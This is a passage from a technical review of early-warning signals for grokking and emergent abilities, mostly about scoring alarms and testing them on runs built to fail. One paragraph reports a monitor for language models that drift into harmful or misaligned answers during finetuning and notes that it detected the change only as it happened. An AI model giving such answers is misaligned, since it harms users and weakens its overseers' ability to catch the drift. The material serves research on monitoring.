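A good fit doesn't rule this out, because avalanche size rises so strongly with $N$ that a straight line will fit well even when the networks don't follow a common law. If we add a network with about 31,600 parameters that is still in the earlier phase, the exponent remains 1.30 and $R^2$ is 0.98.

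The size of such an effect needed to produce Wang's gap of 0.73 depends on the range of network sizes in the fit. The table gives the factor by which updates per parameter would have to differ between the smallest and largest networks.

| Sizes in the fit (parameters) | Factor needed to change D by 0.73 |
|---|---|
| 6,635 to 115,003 | 8.0 |
| 6,635 to 32,955 | 3.2 |
| 6,635 to 20,123 | 2.2 |
| 6,635 to 10,363 | 1.4 |

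If failures were spread over the full range of widths, a difference in phase would have to change the avalanches eightfold to produce the gap, and the gap would be hard to dismiss. If most failures were in the narrowest networks, a 40% change might be enough.

Failures were probably more common in narrow networks. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained two-layer transformers of many widths on modular division, with ten seeds for each combination of size and modulus. The time to generalise fell roughly as $N^{-1.11}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters, so doubling $N$ more than halved it. Kataria, in *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for the Generalization Phase Transition in Grokking*, found a weaker effect in networks without attention, with an exponent of −0.27 for width, though from only three widths. Smaller networks were slower in both studies, and slower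 networks fail more often when the training budget is fixed.

### What the groups had learned by epoch 100

Grokking times in Wang's study ranged from 29 to 3,000 epochs across widths 16 to 128. Wang offers gradients measured at epoch 100 as an early warning of grokking, which they can't be for a run that grokked at epoch 29. The range includes width 16, which isn't in the grokked group, but the fastest runs are more likely to have been wide networks. At least some of the grokked group had therefore very probably generalised before the measurement.

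In ordinary epochs, the grokked group's $D$ rises and falls without clearly crossing 1. Wang calls this an artefact of pooling networks in different phases, and uses the relative clock for this reason. But the figure of 1.02 at epoch 100 comes from the same pooled curve. Failed runs have no grokking time, so Wang had to compare the groups in ordinary epochs, which he had already found misleading.

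The lead of 100–200 epochs is also hard to interpret because grokking times differ so much. Epoch 100 is 2,900 epochs before grokking in the slowest run, but after grokking in the fastest. The epoch at which the two groups' curves separate therefore doesn't give a lead time for any particular run.

A landmark analysis would remove the runs that had already grokked by epoch 100, but the remaining runs would also have to be compared at each width. The removed runs would probably be mostly wide networks, leaving a group that is narrower on average, which could change the fitted exponent again.

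The groups may also differ in whether they had memorised the training set. Wang's labels depend only on test accuracy, so a failed run might have memorised the table, as in ordinary grokking, or might have used a network too small to do so. Song and Ye estimate that their transformers can store about 0.785 bits per parameter. Wang's training set has about 2,785 entries, whose answers contain roughly 5.9 bits each, or about 16,500 bits in total. At that rate, storing them would take about 21,000 parameters, more than the three smallest networks in Wang's grokked group have.

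This is only a rough guide, because the two studies used different transformers and training settings, but it suggests that some of the small networks could not have memorised the whole table. In Song and Ye's experiments, the smallest networks learned neither the training set nor the test set within the budget, and somewhat larger ones generalised without delay. Comparing $D$ among the small networks might therefore mean comparing those that learned the task with those that had not even fitted their training data. Larger networks also memorised faster, so even the networks with enough capacity might have been at different stages of memorisation at epoch 100.

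Wang's account of the failures fits this. The paper lists too few parameters and too short a training budget among the things that prevent grokking, and describes the ungrokked runs as consistent with both. Runs that failed for lack of time are censored, since they might have crossed $D=1$ later. Runs that failed for lack of capacity differ from successful ones in the variable Wang uses to calculate $D$.

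### A single run has no D

Even if the two groups were perfectly matched, the difference between them couldn't be used to classify a single run. The exponent is a slope, which needs at least two points, and one network at one epoch gives only one point, its avalanche size plotted against its number of parameters. Wang and Du require at least three network sizes before they report an exponent.

Wang suggests setting a threshold on $D$ to predict a run's outcome. To apply it, an observer would have to train several networks of different widths alongside the one of interest and fit a line through all of them. That line would describe the whole set, even though some of the networks might grok and others fail. Wang avoided this problem by sorting the runs by outcome before fitting, which is impossible while the runs are still in progress. The study also has no false-alarm rate, because the threshold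 cannot be applied to a single failed run.

Ootani argues that theories of grokking should describe a distribution over runs rather than a representative run. $D$, which exists only for a group of runs, could be part of such a description. To forecast a particular run, though, researchers need a quantity they can measure in that run.

The simplest candidate in Wang's papers is the number of updates per parameter, $s/N$. Wang and Du also divide this by the number of rounds the avalanche lasts. In the XOR paper, Wang measured how unevenly a network's weights are distributed in size. This unevenness rose by about 25% for about 50 epochs, and across 1,000 seeds it peaked within 10 epochs of the jump in accuracy. The result is consistent in individual runs, but a peak so close to the jump gives little or no warning.

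The measure for individual networks was also more informative in language models. Wang and Du found that it was associated with performance during training, whereas $D$ was not significantly correlated with how performance varied with model size (−0.10 in Pico-LM and −0.11 in Pythia).

### The study's predictions

Wang states what would count against the theory, which makes it easier to test than many proposed precursors. $D$ should cross 1 downwards on tasks where it starts above 1, and upwards on tasks where it starts below 1. Changing the ratio of network capacity to data should change the direction or steepness of the crossing, but $D$ should still be similar when the network generalises. Anything that prevents grokking, such as removing weight decay or using too small a network, should also prevent the crossing.

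The last prediction is the most relevant to negative controls, but a short run doesn't test it. If $D$ crosses 1 when a network generalises, it won't yet have crossed 1 in a run stopped before then. The same would be true of any quantity that changes at the same time as test accuracy, including test accuracy itself. A long run that can't generalise would test the prediction, because $D$ would have time to cross 1 but, according to the theory, shouldn't.

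Wang and Du's language models show that $D$ can approach 1 without grokking. In Pythia, it fell from about 1.2 to a narrow band around 1 within the first few hundred to a thousand steps, with no sudden change in the models' behaviour. In Pico-LM, it was close to 1 almost from the beginning. The Pythia test doesn't exactly repeat the addition experiment, because Pythia's developers released saved weights but no gradients, so Wang and Du ran the probe on the differences between successive checkpoints. But they note that the fall in Pythia resembles the early part of the fall in modular addition. They no longer look for a universal crossing, and they describe $D$ as a marker of the transition only in the small grokking tasks.

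### A comparison that would answer the objections

A better test would be to train several dozen seeds at each of the six widths, on the same split of the table, under settings where some seeds grok and others do not. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* shows how to find such settings. It trained 10–30 seeds at each of 13 strengths of weight decay, 210 runs in all, and fitted a curve for the probability of grokking, with its midpoint at a weight decay of 0.0158. Wang's networks would have a different midpoint, and it might vary with width. These differences would not matter as long as the successes and failures at each width shared the same settings.

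The researcher would then choose an epoch in advance and keep only the runs that, by that epoch, had memorised the training set but not begun to generalise. They would first check whether, at a given width, runs that later grok already have a different $s/N$ from runs that don't. This comparison doesn't require an exponent, and because the runs have the same width and age, neither could produce a difference.

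To test $D$ itself, the researcher could fit all the runs together, giving each width the same weight in both groups:

$$\log s=a+D\log N+y\,(b+c\log N)$$

Here $y$ is 1 for runs that go on to grok and 0 for the rest. The coefficient $b$ allows the two groups to differ in overall avalanche size, and $c$ is the difference between their exponents. Wang's figures at epoch 100 give a $c$ of about −0.73. If the gap came from the mix of widths or from runs that had already generalised, $c$ should be close to zero.

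Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, suggest a way to avoid comparisons across widths. They argue that changing the width changes the kind of model, so it isn't a valid way to vary system size. They kept one transformer fixed and varied the modulus instead, with 50 seeds at each combination of modulus and training fraction, all using the same data split. They logged the networks' internal activity every 25 steps, but their main results summarise only the final stage of training and so don't test for an early warning. Running Wang's probe throughout training in a similar design would provide many runs of identical size, and near the training fraction where grokking begins, we would expect some runs to grok and others not to.

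In either design, some failed runs should continue to several times the original budget. If the runs that generalised late had the same early $s/N$ as the other successes, the signal would have predicted, within the original budget, that these networks were going to grok. If their early $s/N$ matched that of the runs that still hadn't generalised, the signal would only have distinguished fast runs from slow ones.

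## From a difference between groups to a usable alarm

Even when runs that grok and runs that fail are well matched, the two groups can differ clearly on average and still overlap so much that a single run's value is of little use for predicting its outcome. To turn the difference into a forecast, researchers need an alarm rule that is fixed in advance and uses only what one run has produced so far. Wang's exponent can't provide such a rule, because a single run doesn't have an exponent.

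### How to score an alarm

The detection rate is the share of grokked runs in which the alarm goes off before grokking. The false-alarm rate is the share of failed runs in which it goes off at all. The lead time is the number of steps between the alarm and grokking. An alarm can easily do well on any one of these measures alone. One that goes off at step 1 of every run detects every grokked run with the longest possible lead time, but it also goes off in every failed run. One that goes off only when test accuracy reaches 98% almost never goes off in a failed run, but it gives almost no warning.

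Most alarms compare a score with a threshold, and lowering the threshold tends to raise both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every threshold. The area under this curve, or AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen grokked run has a higher score than a randomly chosen failed run, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. AUROC summarises performance across all thresholds, but anyone using the alarm has to choose one. It also does not measure lead time, so a score calculated after training has ended can have an AUROC of 1 without forecasting anything.

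The probability that an alarm is right also depends on the base rate, the share of all runs that grok. The earlier formula for $P(G\mid S)$ implies that an alarm multiplies the odds of grokking by the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate. If both rates are 90%, the alarm carries no information.

### A detector tested on new seeds

Few grokking studies report all of these numbers, but Wang and colleagues do. They look for a signal in a network's confidence in the correct answers. They trained 41 transformers on 40% of the addition table modulo 97, for up to 6,000 steps each. The runs covered eight seeds at each of five weight decays, plus one trial run.

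Every two steps, they recorded the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct answer on each of 100 training examples. They reduced these 100 numbers to 19 percentiles, which describe how the network's confidence varies across the examples. For each 500-step window, they then fitted a linear rule that predicts the next percentiles from recent ones. If $\xi_t$ is the list of percentiles over a few consecutive records and $\hat\xi_t$ is the rule's reconstruction of it, the residual is

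$$\text{Res}=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_t\lVert\xi_t-\hat\xi_t\rVert^2}{\sum_t\lVert\xi_t\rVert^2}}$$

The residual is low while the network's confidence changes in a regular way, such as a steady drift, and high when the changes are too irregular for a simple linear rule to describe. Wang and colleagues expect this irregularity around grokking.

Their alarm goes off when the residual exceeds ten times the run's own baseline in two consecutive windows. To use such an alarm during training, researchers have to take the baseline from completed windows, much as Xu's rule uses the median of a run's first three measurements. Researchers also have to date the alarm from the end of the second window. Dating it from the start of the first would add 1,000 steps, the length of both windows, to every lead time.

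Wang and colleagues chose the factor of ten and the two-window requirement as rules of thumb and did not tune them on the test runs. They tested the alarm on four new seeds, leaving out the runs with the strongest weight decay because these generalised early. Of the remaining 17 runs, 5 grokked and 12 failed. The AUROC was 0.93, meaning that the grokked run scored higher in 56 of the 60 possible pairs of one grokked and one failed run.

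The alarm itself did much less well. It went off before grokking in 4 of the 5 grokked runs, with a median lead of 1,068 steps, but it also went off in 6 of the 12 failed runs. Of these ten alarms, four were right, or 40%. Since 29% of the runs grokked anyway, an alarm raised the probability of grokking by only 11 percentage points. If 5% of runs grokked, as might happen in a search through many untested settings, an alarm with the same rates would be right about 8% of the time:

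$$\frac{0.8\times0.05}{0.8\times0.05+0.5\times0.95}=\frac{0.04}{0.515}\approx0.08$$

Wang and colleagues also report results for a more sensitive rule and a stricter one. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their counts.

| Residual must exceed | Grokked runs detected | False alarms | Median lead (steps) | Alarms that are right | If 5% of runs grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × baseline, once | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 | 1,774 | 31% | 5% |
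| 10 × baseline, twice in a row | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 | 1,068 | 40% | 8% |
| 20 × baseline, once | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 | not given | 40% | 8% |

The most sensitive rule has perfect detection and the longest lead, but its alarms are almost uninformative. All these rates are uncertain because there are so few runs. For the main rule, the 95% confidence intervals are 28% to 99.5% for detection and 21% to 79% for false alarms.

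These results don't fit on a single ROC curve with an area of 0.93, although Wang and colleagues describe the rules as one detector at different cut-offs. If a detector catches only 40% of grokked runs at a false-alarm rate of 25%, and 80% at a rate of 50%, the area under its curve can be at most 0.80. The mismatch probably arises because the detection rates count an alarm after grokking as a miss, while the AUROC ranks whole runs regardless of when the alarm came. If so, the table is a better guide to how well the residual forecasts grokking, because 0.93 measures how well it sorts finished runs.

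Leaving out late alarms also makes the lead time look longer. The alarm went off in all five grokked runs, but in one of them only after the run had grokked. The median lead time of 1,068 steps excludes that run. Including it lowers the median to 574 steps, with a confidence interval from −226 to 2,426. Lead times of −226, 142, 574, 1,562 and 2,426, for example, would give both medians. The lower median is closer to what a user could expect, because nobody can know in advance which alarms will be late.

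Wang and colleagues also applied the rule to the four seeds they had used earlier. It never went off, so it missed all 5 grokked runs and gave no false alarms in the 11 failed ones. By comparison, 11 of the 17 runs with new seeds set off the alarm. If the two sets were equally likely to set it off, a split this uneven would occur less than once in 10,000 times. The sets must therefore have differed systematically, perhaps in the size of their baselines. Over both sets, the detection rate was 4 in 10 and the false-alarm rate was 6 in 23. Wang and colleagues describe this as sensitivity to the choice of seeds and say that the reused seeds don't validate the threshold.

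### Detecting grokking or detecting weight decay

The failed runs appear to have had weaker weight decay than the grokked ones. Four seeds at each of the weight decays 0, 0.25 and 0.5 would account for the 12 runs that failed, and the same four seeds at a weight decay of 1, plus the trial run, would account for the five that grokked. If this reading is right, weight decay alone could have sorted all 17 runs perfectly before training began, which is better than the residual did.

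A detector in such a test can score well by responding to any effect of weight decay, most obviously the size of the weights. In a pool of 22 runs, Wang and colleagues scored each run by the largest value a measurement reached. The AUROC was 0.98 for the total size of the weights, 0.99 for its rate of change, and 0.41 for the residual, which is slightly worse than guessing.

Peak residuals were higher without weight decay (0.78 on average) than at a weight decay of 1 (0.63). This may partly be because the residual is a relative error. Without weight decay, a network can become extremely confident on its training examples, which brings the log-probabilities close to zero and makes small fluctuations look large by comparison. Measuring each run against its own baseline helps, but half of the failed runs with new seeds still set off the alarm.

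Wang and colleagues tested whether the residual merely tracks the size of the weights. In runs with a weight decay of 1, they changed the weights slightly at random and measured how far accuracy moved from the undisturbed run's over the next 1,000 steps. Changes of 1% had about 3.8 times as much effect in windows with a high residual as in windows with a low one. When they regrouped the same 21 runs by the size of the weights, the effect in high-weight windows was 0.41 times that in low-weight windows. They conclude that the residual does not merely track weight size.

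But a ratio of 0.41 also means that networks were 2.4 times as sensitive when their weights were small. Wang and colleagues note that the residual tends to be high when the weights are small, so the two groupings select neighbouring stretches of training. A high residual could still simply reflect small weights. The control also covers only runs at a weight decay of 1, so it can't show what the alarm responds to when weight decay varies between runs. A test at a single weight decay would settle that, but all the runs at 1 grokked, so that setting has no failed runs for calculating a false-alarm rate.

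The failed runs are also doubtful negative controls. Some of the networks without weight decay generalised after more than 500,000 steps, so they counted as failures only because the runs were cut off at 6,000. The networks without weight decay had also reached an average test accuracy of 32.5%, far above chance. A network could reach about 40% here by memorising the training set and learning only that a + b equals b + a. Some of the false alarms may therefore have been responses to real but partial learning, although they are still false as forecasts of grokking within 6,000 steps.

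Wang and colleagues claim less for the residual than its AUROC might lead readers to expect. They present it as a way to locate periods worth examining within a run, and they don't claim that it predicts grokking in general, works across architectures or replaces weight size as a way to tell runs apart. The same rule gave shorter lead times on modular multiplication and failed in some tests with other training fractions. When they halved the learning rate each time the alarm went off, grokking did not reliably come sooner, and one run in ten failed to grok.

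An earlier attempt to predict whether a run will grok has a similar problem with settings. In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) wanted to avoid training for 10,000 steps with settings that would never work. They trained transformers over a grid of learning rates and weight decays and measured how strongly the training loss oscillated in the first 400 steps. To do this, they removed the slow trend from the loss curve and calculated the energy of what remained, which is closely related to its variance. A map of this energy across the grid resembled that of the final validation accuracy.

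This would be a very early warning, and it needs no test data. But the evidence is mainly that the maps look alike, with no threshold, detection rate or false-alarm rate. Each point on the grid also has different settings, and the learning rate affects both the oscillations and the outcome. Notsawo and colleagues report that high learning rates can increase oscillations without leading to grokking. They add that either a positive or a negative correlation with generalisation could be informative, so their method doesn't fix in advance which direction counts as an alarm. The maps could help someone choose settings, but they don't show that oscillations distinguish successful from failed seeds at the same settings.

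Notsawo and colleagues fitted a curve to the grokking times of settings known to work, and counted other settings as failures if they had not generalised by 1,000 steps after the time the curve predicted. They acknowledged that a failed run is hard to define, since a run counted as a failure might still grok later.

### Lead times from runs that succeeded

Other studies report lead times of similar length but measure them mainly in runs that grokked. Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, examines how a network groups examples with the same answer. Just before the output layer, each example corresponds to a point in a space with 128 dimensions. Golwala finds the centre of the points for each answer and calculates

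$$\text{ILDR}=\frac{\text{mean squared distance between centres}}{\text{mean squared distance of points from their own centre}}$$

The ratio rises as the network separates examples with different answers and draws together those with the same answer. Golwala raises a flag when the ratio exceeds 2.5 times its value at step 3,000, a threshold chosen on one separate seed and then kept fixed. On multiplication modulo 97, all eight seeds grokked, and the flag appeared before grokking in every run, by 950 ± 250 steps.

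A timer that ignored the network could have matched this. The eight runs reached 95% test accuracy between steps 4,200 and 5,900, so a timer set for step 4,000 would also have gone off before each run reached that accuracy, by an average of 1,100 steps. The distance ratio does contain some information that the timer lacks, because its leads vary by 250 steps from run to run and the timer's would vary by about 470. But this information is about when a successful run will grok. Golwala did not test the flag on ordinary failed runs, so its false-alarm rate on them is unknown. The timer's would be 100%.

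In one experiment, Golwala cut the learning rate tenfold as soon as the flag appeared, and two of three networks did not grok within 20,000 steps. Those two are the only runs in the study that clearly failed to grok. They can't be used to estimate a false-alarm rate either, because the cut made in response to the flag probably stopped them from grokking.

The fixed baseline also limits how early the rule can raise the flag. The rule measures the baseline at step 3,000 and first checks for a rise at step 3,100. A network trained on 40% of the table grokked at step 3,000 and was flagged at step 3,500, while one trained on 50% grokked and was flagged at step 3,100. The rule therefore could not have flagged either network before it grokked. Golwala attributes the missing lead to the network reorganising and generalising almost simultaneously when it has plenty of data, which may also be true.

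Truong and colleagues measured the lead time of spectral entropy in ten runs on addition modulo 97, all of which grokked. They dated the alarm to a fall in entropy of more than 0.05 over about 1,000 steps, a separate rule from their threshold of 0.609. The alarm preceded grokking in all ten runs, by an average of 1,020 steps. On composing permutations of five objects, all ten runs again grokked, but the alarm preceded grokking in only five. Truong and colleagues suggest that grokking came too soon for a 1,000-step window to work well.

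The paper also reports a mean advance warning of 12,370 steps for a formula that predicts the grokking time from the current entropy, counted from the first prediction within 20% of the correct step. Nobody watching a run could know that the prediction had just become accurate, so this figure isn't a lead time for an alarm. The average prediction error of about 4% is for the last moment before grokking, when always predicting "at the next evaluation" would have been right. Only the perceptron comparison tests the entropy signal on a clear failure, and the perceptron's entropy collapsed without grokking.

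### What ten out of ten establishes

Detecting 10 out of 10 grokked runs only loosely limits how often an alarm misses. If the true detection rate is $d$, the chance of ten detections in ten independent grokked runs is $d^{10}$. It falls to 2.5% at $d=0.692$, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 69.2% to 100%, as Truong and colleagues report. An alarm that misses three in ten grokked runs on average could still plausibly detect all ten.

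The record contains no information about false alarms, which can only occur in runs that don't grok. More grokked runs would narrow only the interval for the detection rate.

Adding ten failed runs would help less than we might expect. If none of them set off the alarm, the same calculation for the false-alarm rate $f$ gives

$$(1-f)^{10}=0.025\quad\Rightarrow\quad f\approx0.31$$

so a false-alarm rate of 31% would still be within the 95% interval. Suppose that the alarm detects every grokked run, has a false-alarm rate of 31% and monitors runs of which 5% grok. It would be wrong about six times out of seven. To bring the upper limit below 5%, researchers would need 72 failed runs without a single false alarm. The runs also have to be independent and resemble those on which people will use the alarm. Seventy-two failures without weight decay would reveal little about failures with it.

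### Which behavioural change the alarm must precede

An alarm can also seem early because the measure it is compared with is slow to register a change. Accuracy depends only on whether the correct answer has the highest probability. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a network whose probability for the correct answer rises from 0.01 to 0.45 on every test example. If one wrong answer is always slightly more probable, accuracy stays at zero throughout, while test loss, the average of $-\log p$ for the correct answer, falls from 4.6 to 0.8. A signal that appeared halfway through this change would precede any rise in accuracy but come after the outputs had clearly begun to improve.

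Golwala's results suggest that the choice matters in practice. The 950-step lead is the time until test accuracy passes 95%. In a separate experiment with five seeds, accuracy 200 steps after the flag was already 35%, 32%, 37%, 7% and 99%, against about 1% for guessing. Accuracy had therefore risen above chance within 200 steps of the flag, and perhaps before it, even though 95% was up to 2,000 steps away. The distance ratio is calculated from test examples and their correct answers, as test loss is, so test loss would be a fairer comparison than a 95% accuracy threshold.

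An internal measure can start to change only shortly before test loss does. Lin and Wang adapted one such measure, restricted loss, to their main parity task. Restricted loss estimates how well the part of a network that carries the general solution performs by itself. In runs that took thousands of epochs to generalise, it began to fall only about 50 epochs before ordinary test loss.

Test loss needs a carefully defined alarm too. Notsawo and colleagues found that validation loss first fell, then rose and finally dropped towards zero as the network grokked. An alarm triggered by the first fall would go off near the start of training. One alternative is to wait until the loss is a fixed percentage below its highest value so far, with the percentage chosen before the test. Researchers could then set the internal alarm and the test-loss alarm to the same false-alarm rate and report how much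 earlier the internal one goes off.

Scoring an alarm this way can show that it detects a change only as it happens. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) describes a monitor for language models that start giving harmful or otherwise misaligned answers during further training. In 24 of 36 test runs, both the actual rate of such answers and the monitor's estimate passed 6%. The alarm was early in 4 of those runs, simultaneous in 16 and late in 4, with an average lead of 0.4 steps. The monitor gave essentially no advance warning, but it could still be useful if it takes fewer resources than testing the model's answers directly.

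A signal that correlates strongly with the time of the change doesn't necessarily give useful warning either. Howe studied when small language models learn to continue a repeated sequence, and compared an internal precursor with the best possible threshold on training loss. Both ranked 30 runs by when the ability would appear, with a correlation of 0.977. The median lead was 975 steps for the precursor and 50 for the loss threshold.

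## Testing early signals on runs built to fail

All 30 of those language models learned to continue repeated sequences, so they can't be used to measure how often the precursor gives a false alarm. To measure that rate, Howe trained blocked runs, in which the network could not learn the ability and any alarm was therefore false.

### Forecasting grokking with a limit on false alarms

Howe first tried to forecast grokking itself, using 466 existing runs. The runs trained transformers on modular arithmetic and networks without attention on MNIST digits. Some came from experiments that interfered with training, for instance by holding the overall size of the weights fixed. These interventions changed the grokking time by up to a factor of about 100.

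Each forecaster could raise at most one alarm per run. Howe chose the thresholds on one set of runs and scored them on another. A forecaster could raise alarms in at most 5% of the failed runs, and each set had to contain at least five failed runs. Howe added this minimum after fitting a forecaster to a set with only one failed run.

Five runs is still a very small sample for testing the 5% limit on false alarms. One false alarm would be a rate of 20%, so a forecaster passes only if it raises none. But a forecaster with a true false-alarm rate of 20% would pass about a third of the time, because $0.8^5\approx0.33$.

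The best forecaster for the MNIST networks combined several measurements. On held-out seeds, it gave a median warning of 10,400 steps, or 60% of the delay, with no false alarms in networks that had learned the wrong internal structure. On fresh runs, the median warning was 18,000 steps, well above the preregistered target of 5,200. The false-alarm count excludes runs that failed only because they ran out of time. Chou and colleagues also argue that the delay in this kind of MNIST setup comes from damage early in training. If so, the forecaster may partly be predicting when the network recovers from that damage.

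Howe then chose the forecasters using only ordinary runs and tested them on runs with interventions. A forecaster based on weight size gave a median warning of zero steps, because the interventions held the weights at sizes where ordinary networks never generalise. The combined forecaster also failed, because it relied partly on weight size to avoid false alarms and the interventions made weight size misleading. A simpler probe, based only on the contents of the network's representation, still gave 4,400–16,400 steps of warning, but it was prone to false alarms when the failed runs resembled successful ones.

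Howe got around this by combining the simpler probe with a range of weight sizes in which earlier experiments had suggested grokking was possible. This gave 12,400 steps of warning on the altered runs and missed none of them. But the method requires knowing beforehand why these networks grok. Thresholds fitted to MNIST did not work on arithmetic, or vice versa.

Two other results were worse. One set of arithmetic runs included networks that had built the internal structure for the task but could not generalise. No forecaster met the 5% limit on this set, because these blocked networks showed more apparent progress than the successful ones did before they grokked. Many of the blocked runs would also have crossed any threshold low enough to detect the successful ones.

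The other failure was a spectral probe that needed no labelled data. In validation it had given 34,200 steps of warning, more than three times the combined forecaster's. In a preregistered confirmation, the probe raised false alarms on new runs with the wrong structure. Howe found that within individual runs the probe had mostly been detecting the intervention rather than approaching generalisation.

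### A circuit that forms before copying

For language models, Howe chose an ability with a known precursor. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe how small transformers continue a repeated sequence. Suppose a text has mentioned "Dr Okafor" and has now reached "Dr" again. Two attention heads in different layers work together to predict "Okafor":

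1. A previous-token head, in the earlier layer, copies information about each token into the position after it. The position of "Okafor" now contains the information that "Dr" came just before.
2. An induction head, in the later layer, looks for positions that followed an earlier copy of the current token. It finds "Okafor" and makes the model more likely to predict it.

The second step uses the result of the first, so a one-layer model can't form this circuit. Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form abruptly, early in the training of models with two or more layers.

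Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers with identical settings and different seeds on an invented language in which each token depends on the one before and passages repeat at varying distances. The distances vary because, in Howe's first design, a network could copy by looking back a fixed number of places, which needs no induction head. The alarm goes off when the previous-token score in the first layer reaches 0.10. The model counts as having the ability once repetition lowers its loss by at least 2 nats at two evaluations in a row. A 2-nat drop means it typically gives the correct token about 7.4 times as much probability.

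The models acquired the ability between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The precursor's median lead was 975 steps, about 15% of the training needed to acquire the ability, and the lead varied only from 825 to 1,125 steps. The training-loss rule had a median lead of 50 steps and was 25 steps late in at least one run, even though Howe chose its threshold with hindsight. But Howe had preregistered rank correlation as the only measure for comparing the two rules, and both scored 0.977, so they officially tied.

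In all 30 runs, a timer set for step 5,600 would also have gone off before the ability appeared, by 50 to 1,800 steps. The precursor is much more precise. Howe used 15 of the seeds to estimate the forecast's margin of error, then predicted an interval about 300 steps wide for each of the other 15. All 15 intervals contained the step at which the ability appeared.

Ten of Howe's 15 blocked runs used the same language without any repetition, so the networks had nothing to learn copying from. The other five used networks with only one layer. None of the 15 runs acquired the ability or set off the alarm. In the runs without repetition, the highest previous-token scores were between 0.036 and 0.061.

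Howe had expected the previous-token head to form in those ten runs anyway. It didn't, because the current token is all that's needed to predict the next one in this language unless passages repeat. Without repetition, neither the head nor the ability it precedes improves prediction. These runs therefore can't show whether the alarm would trigger in a network where looking further back is useful for some other reason.

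### A language that rewards the precursor

To test this, Howe built a harder language in which the next token depends on the previous token as well as the current one, so a previous-token head is useful even if the network never learns to copy. Two earlier versions of the language had failed. One was unlearnable, so forming the head would not have helped the network, and the other was so rich that the networks did not learn to copy within the budget.

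The precursor set off the alarm in all 10 blocked runs, between steps 650 and 4,400. Howe had predicted this failure and fixed a second rule in advance, which raises an alarm only if the previous-token score and an early, partial improvement in copying are present at the same evaluation. The combined rule raised no false alarms in the 10 blocked runs. In 10 successful runs, it went off a median of 1,900 steps before the ability appeared, and the order of the alarms across runs exactly matched the order in which the networks acquired the ability.

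The combined rule gives a signal only after the model's copying has begun to improve, so it is not purely a precursor. Its lead is the time from the first signs of copying to a fixed level of skill. This lead could still be useful, but it isn't comparable with the 975 steps, which come from an internal measurement alone. In the simpler language, the early improvement in copying had almost no correlation with when the ability appeared (−0.03).

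The length of the warning also depends on how fast the network trains. The rule that the ability appears 975 steps after the alarm, give or take 150, was correct in 10 of 10 runs with a wider network and less repetition, and in 9 of 10 with a new language of the simpler type. But halving the learning rate or the batch size made the warning about 2.3 times as long. Across 80 runs, Howe found that the alarm came at a fairly constant fraction of the time to emergence, with a median of 0.843. The revised forecast is therefore that the ability will appear between 1.11 and 1.36 times the step of the alarm. This was correct in all five runs at a new learning rate.

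The revised rule is much less precise. An alarm at step 5,500 gives an interval from about 6,100 to 7,500, while the 30 original runs together ranged from 5,650 to 7,400. The rule can adjust for a change in training speed, but it does little to distinguish one seed from another.

### What 33 blocked runs can and can't rule out

Howe counts 33 blocked runs across all the language-model experiments, with no false alarms if the combined rule is used for the harder language. If these runs were independent draws from one population, the 95% interval for the false-alarm rate would extend to about 11%, since $0.894^{33}\approx0.025$. At that rate, if 5% of runs succeed and the alarm detects all of them, only about one alarm in three would be correct.

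Pooling the 33 runs also hides differences between them. In 23 of them, the precursor alone raised no false alarms either. Those runs would have put the upper limit on the precursor's false-alarm rate at about 15%, but the rate was 100% in the harder language, which accounts for the other 10 runs. The limit therefore applies only to runs like those already tested. Only the 10 runs in the harder language tested whether the combined rule removes false alarms, and finding none in 10 runs is compatible with a rate of up to 31%.

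Blocked runs also differ from runs that fail by chance, which have the same data and architecture as the successful ones and may have built most of the circuit. Removing the repetition or a layer changes training from the first step, and an early signal may be absent only because of that change. The harder language comes closer to a natural failure because the blocked networks build half of the circuit. But Howe could design it only because researchers already knew the two halves.

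A less drastic way to block the ability is to make repetition rare or unreliable. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained 60 small models on text, controlling how often a token recurred and how often the same token followed it as before. When a tenth of the tokens were recurrences, induction heads formed if the same token followed at least 30% of the time, but not if it followed 10% or 20% of the time. Training many seeds near this boundary might produce both successes and failures on identical data.

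Failures of this kind do occur naturally in larger models. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) reset the final attention layer and output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters, to random values. They then trained it further on news mixed with multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU. When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, the 80 runs split into two groups. One group scored near zero because the models did not answer in the required format, and the other scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. With 5% exam questions, most runs failed, and with more than 20%, all succeeded.

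The 10% mixture would provide dozens of failed runs with the same settings as the successes, without the need to pretrain 80 models. However, some of the failures might have succeeded with more training. All 80 runs also start with identical weights in most of the network, so they have fewer ways to differ than models trained from scratch. A signal that works on these runs might be specific to relearning an answer format.

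### Why large models lack these controls

Developers of the largest models seldom have even one comparison run. Training costs so much that they usually train only once with any given settings, and they have little reason to pay for a second model that they know will lack an ability. Howe suggests building a library of blocked runs.

Runs can be built to fail at induction even with real text. When Aoyama and colleagues selected passages so that only 30% contained a repeated pair of tokens, induction heads did not form during a billion tokens of training. For most abilities that worry developers, nobody knows which data to remove or which internal structure comes first. Developers could calibrate an alarm on small models prevented from learning an ability, then apply it to a large model, but an alarm can easily fail when the training recipe changes, as the grokking forecasters show.

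Public models can at least show the order of events. Howe examined the published checkpoints of five Pythia models. At step 512, the previous-token score had reached 0.37, but the benefit from repetition was only 0.022 nats. By the next checkpoint, step 1,000, the benefit had risen to 9.7 nats. Howe found the same order in two generations of OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI. The first generation had formed the precursor by 8 billion tokens and could copy by 12 billion. The second had formed the precursor by 1 billion tokens and could copy at the next checkpoint examined, at 21 billion.

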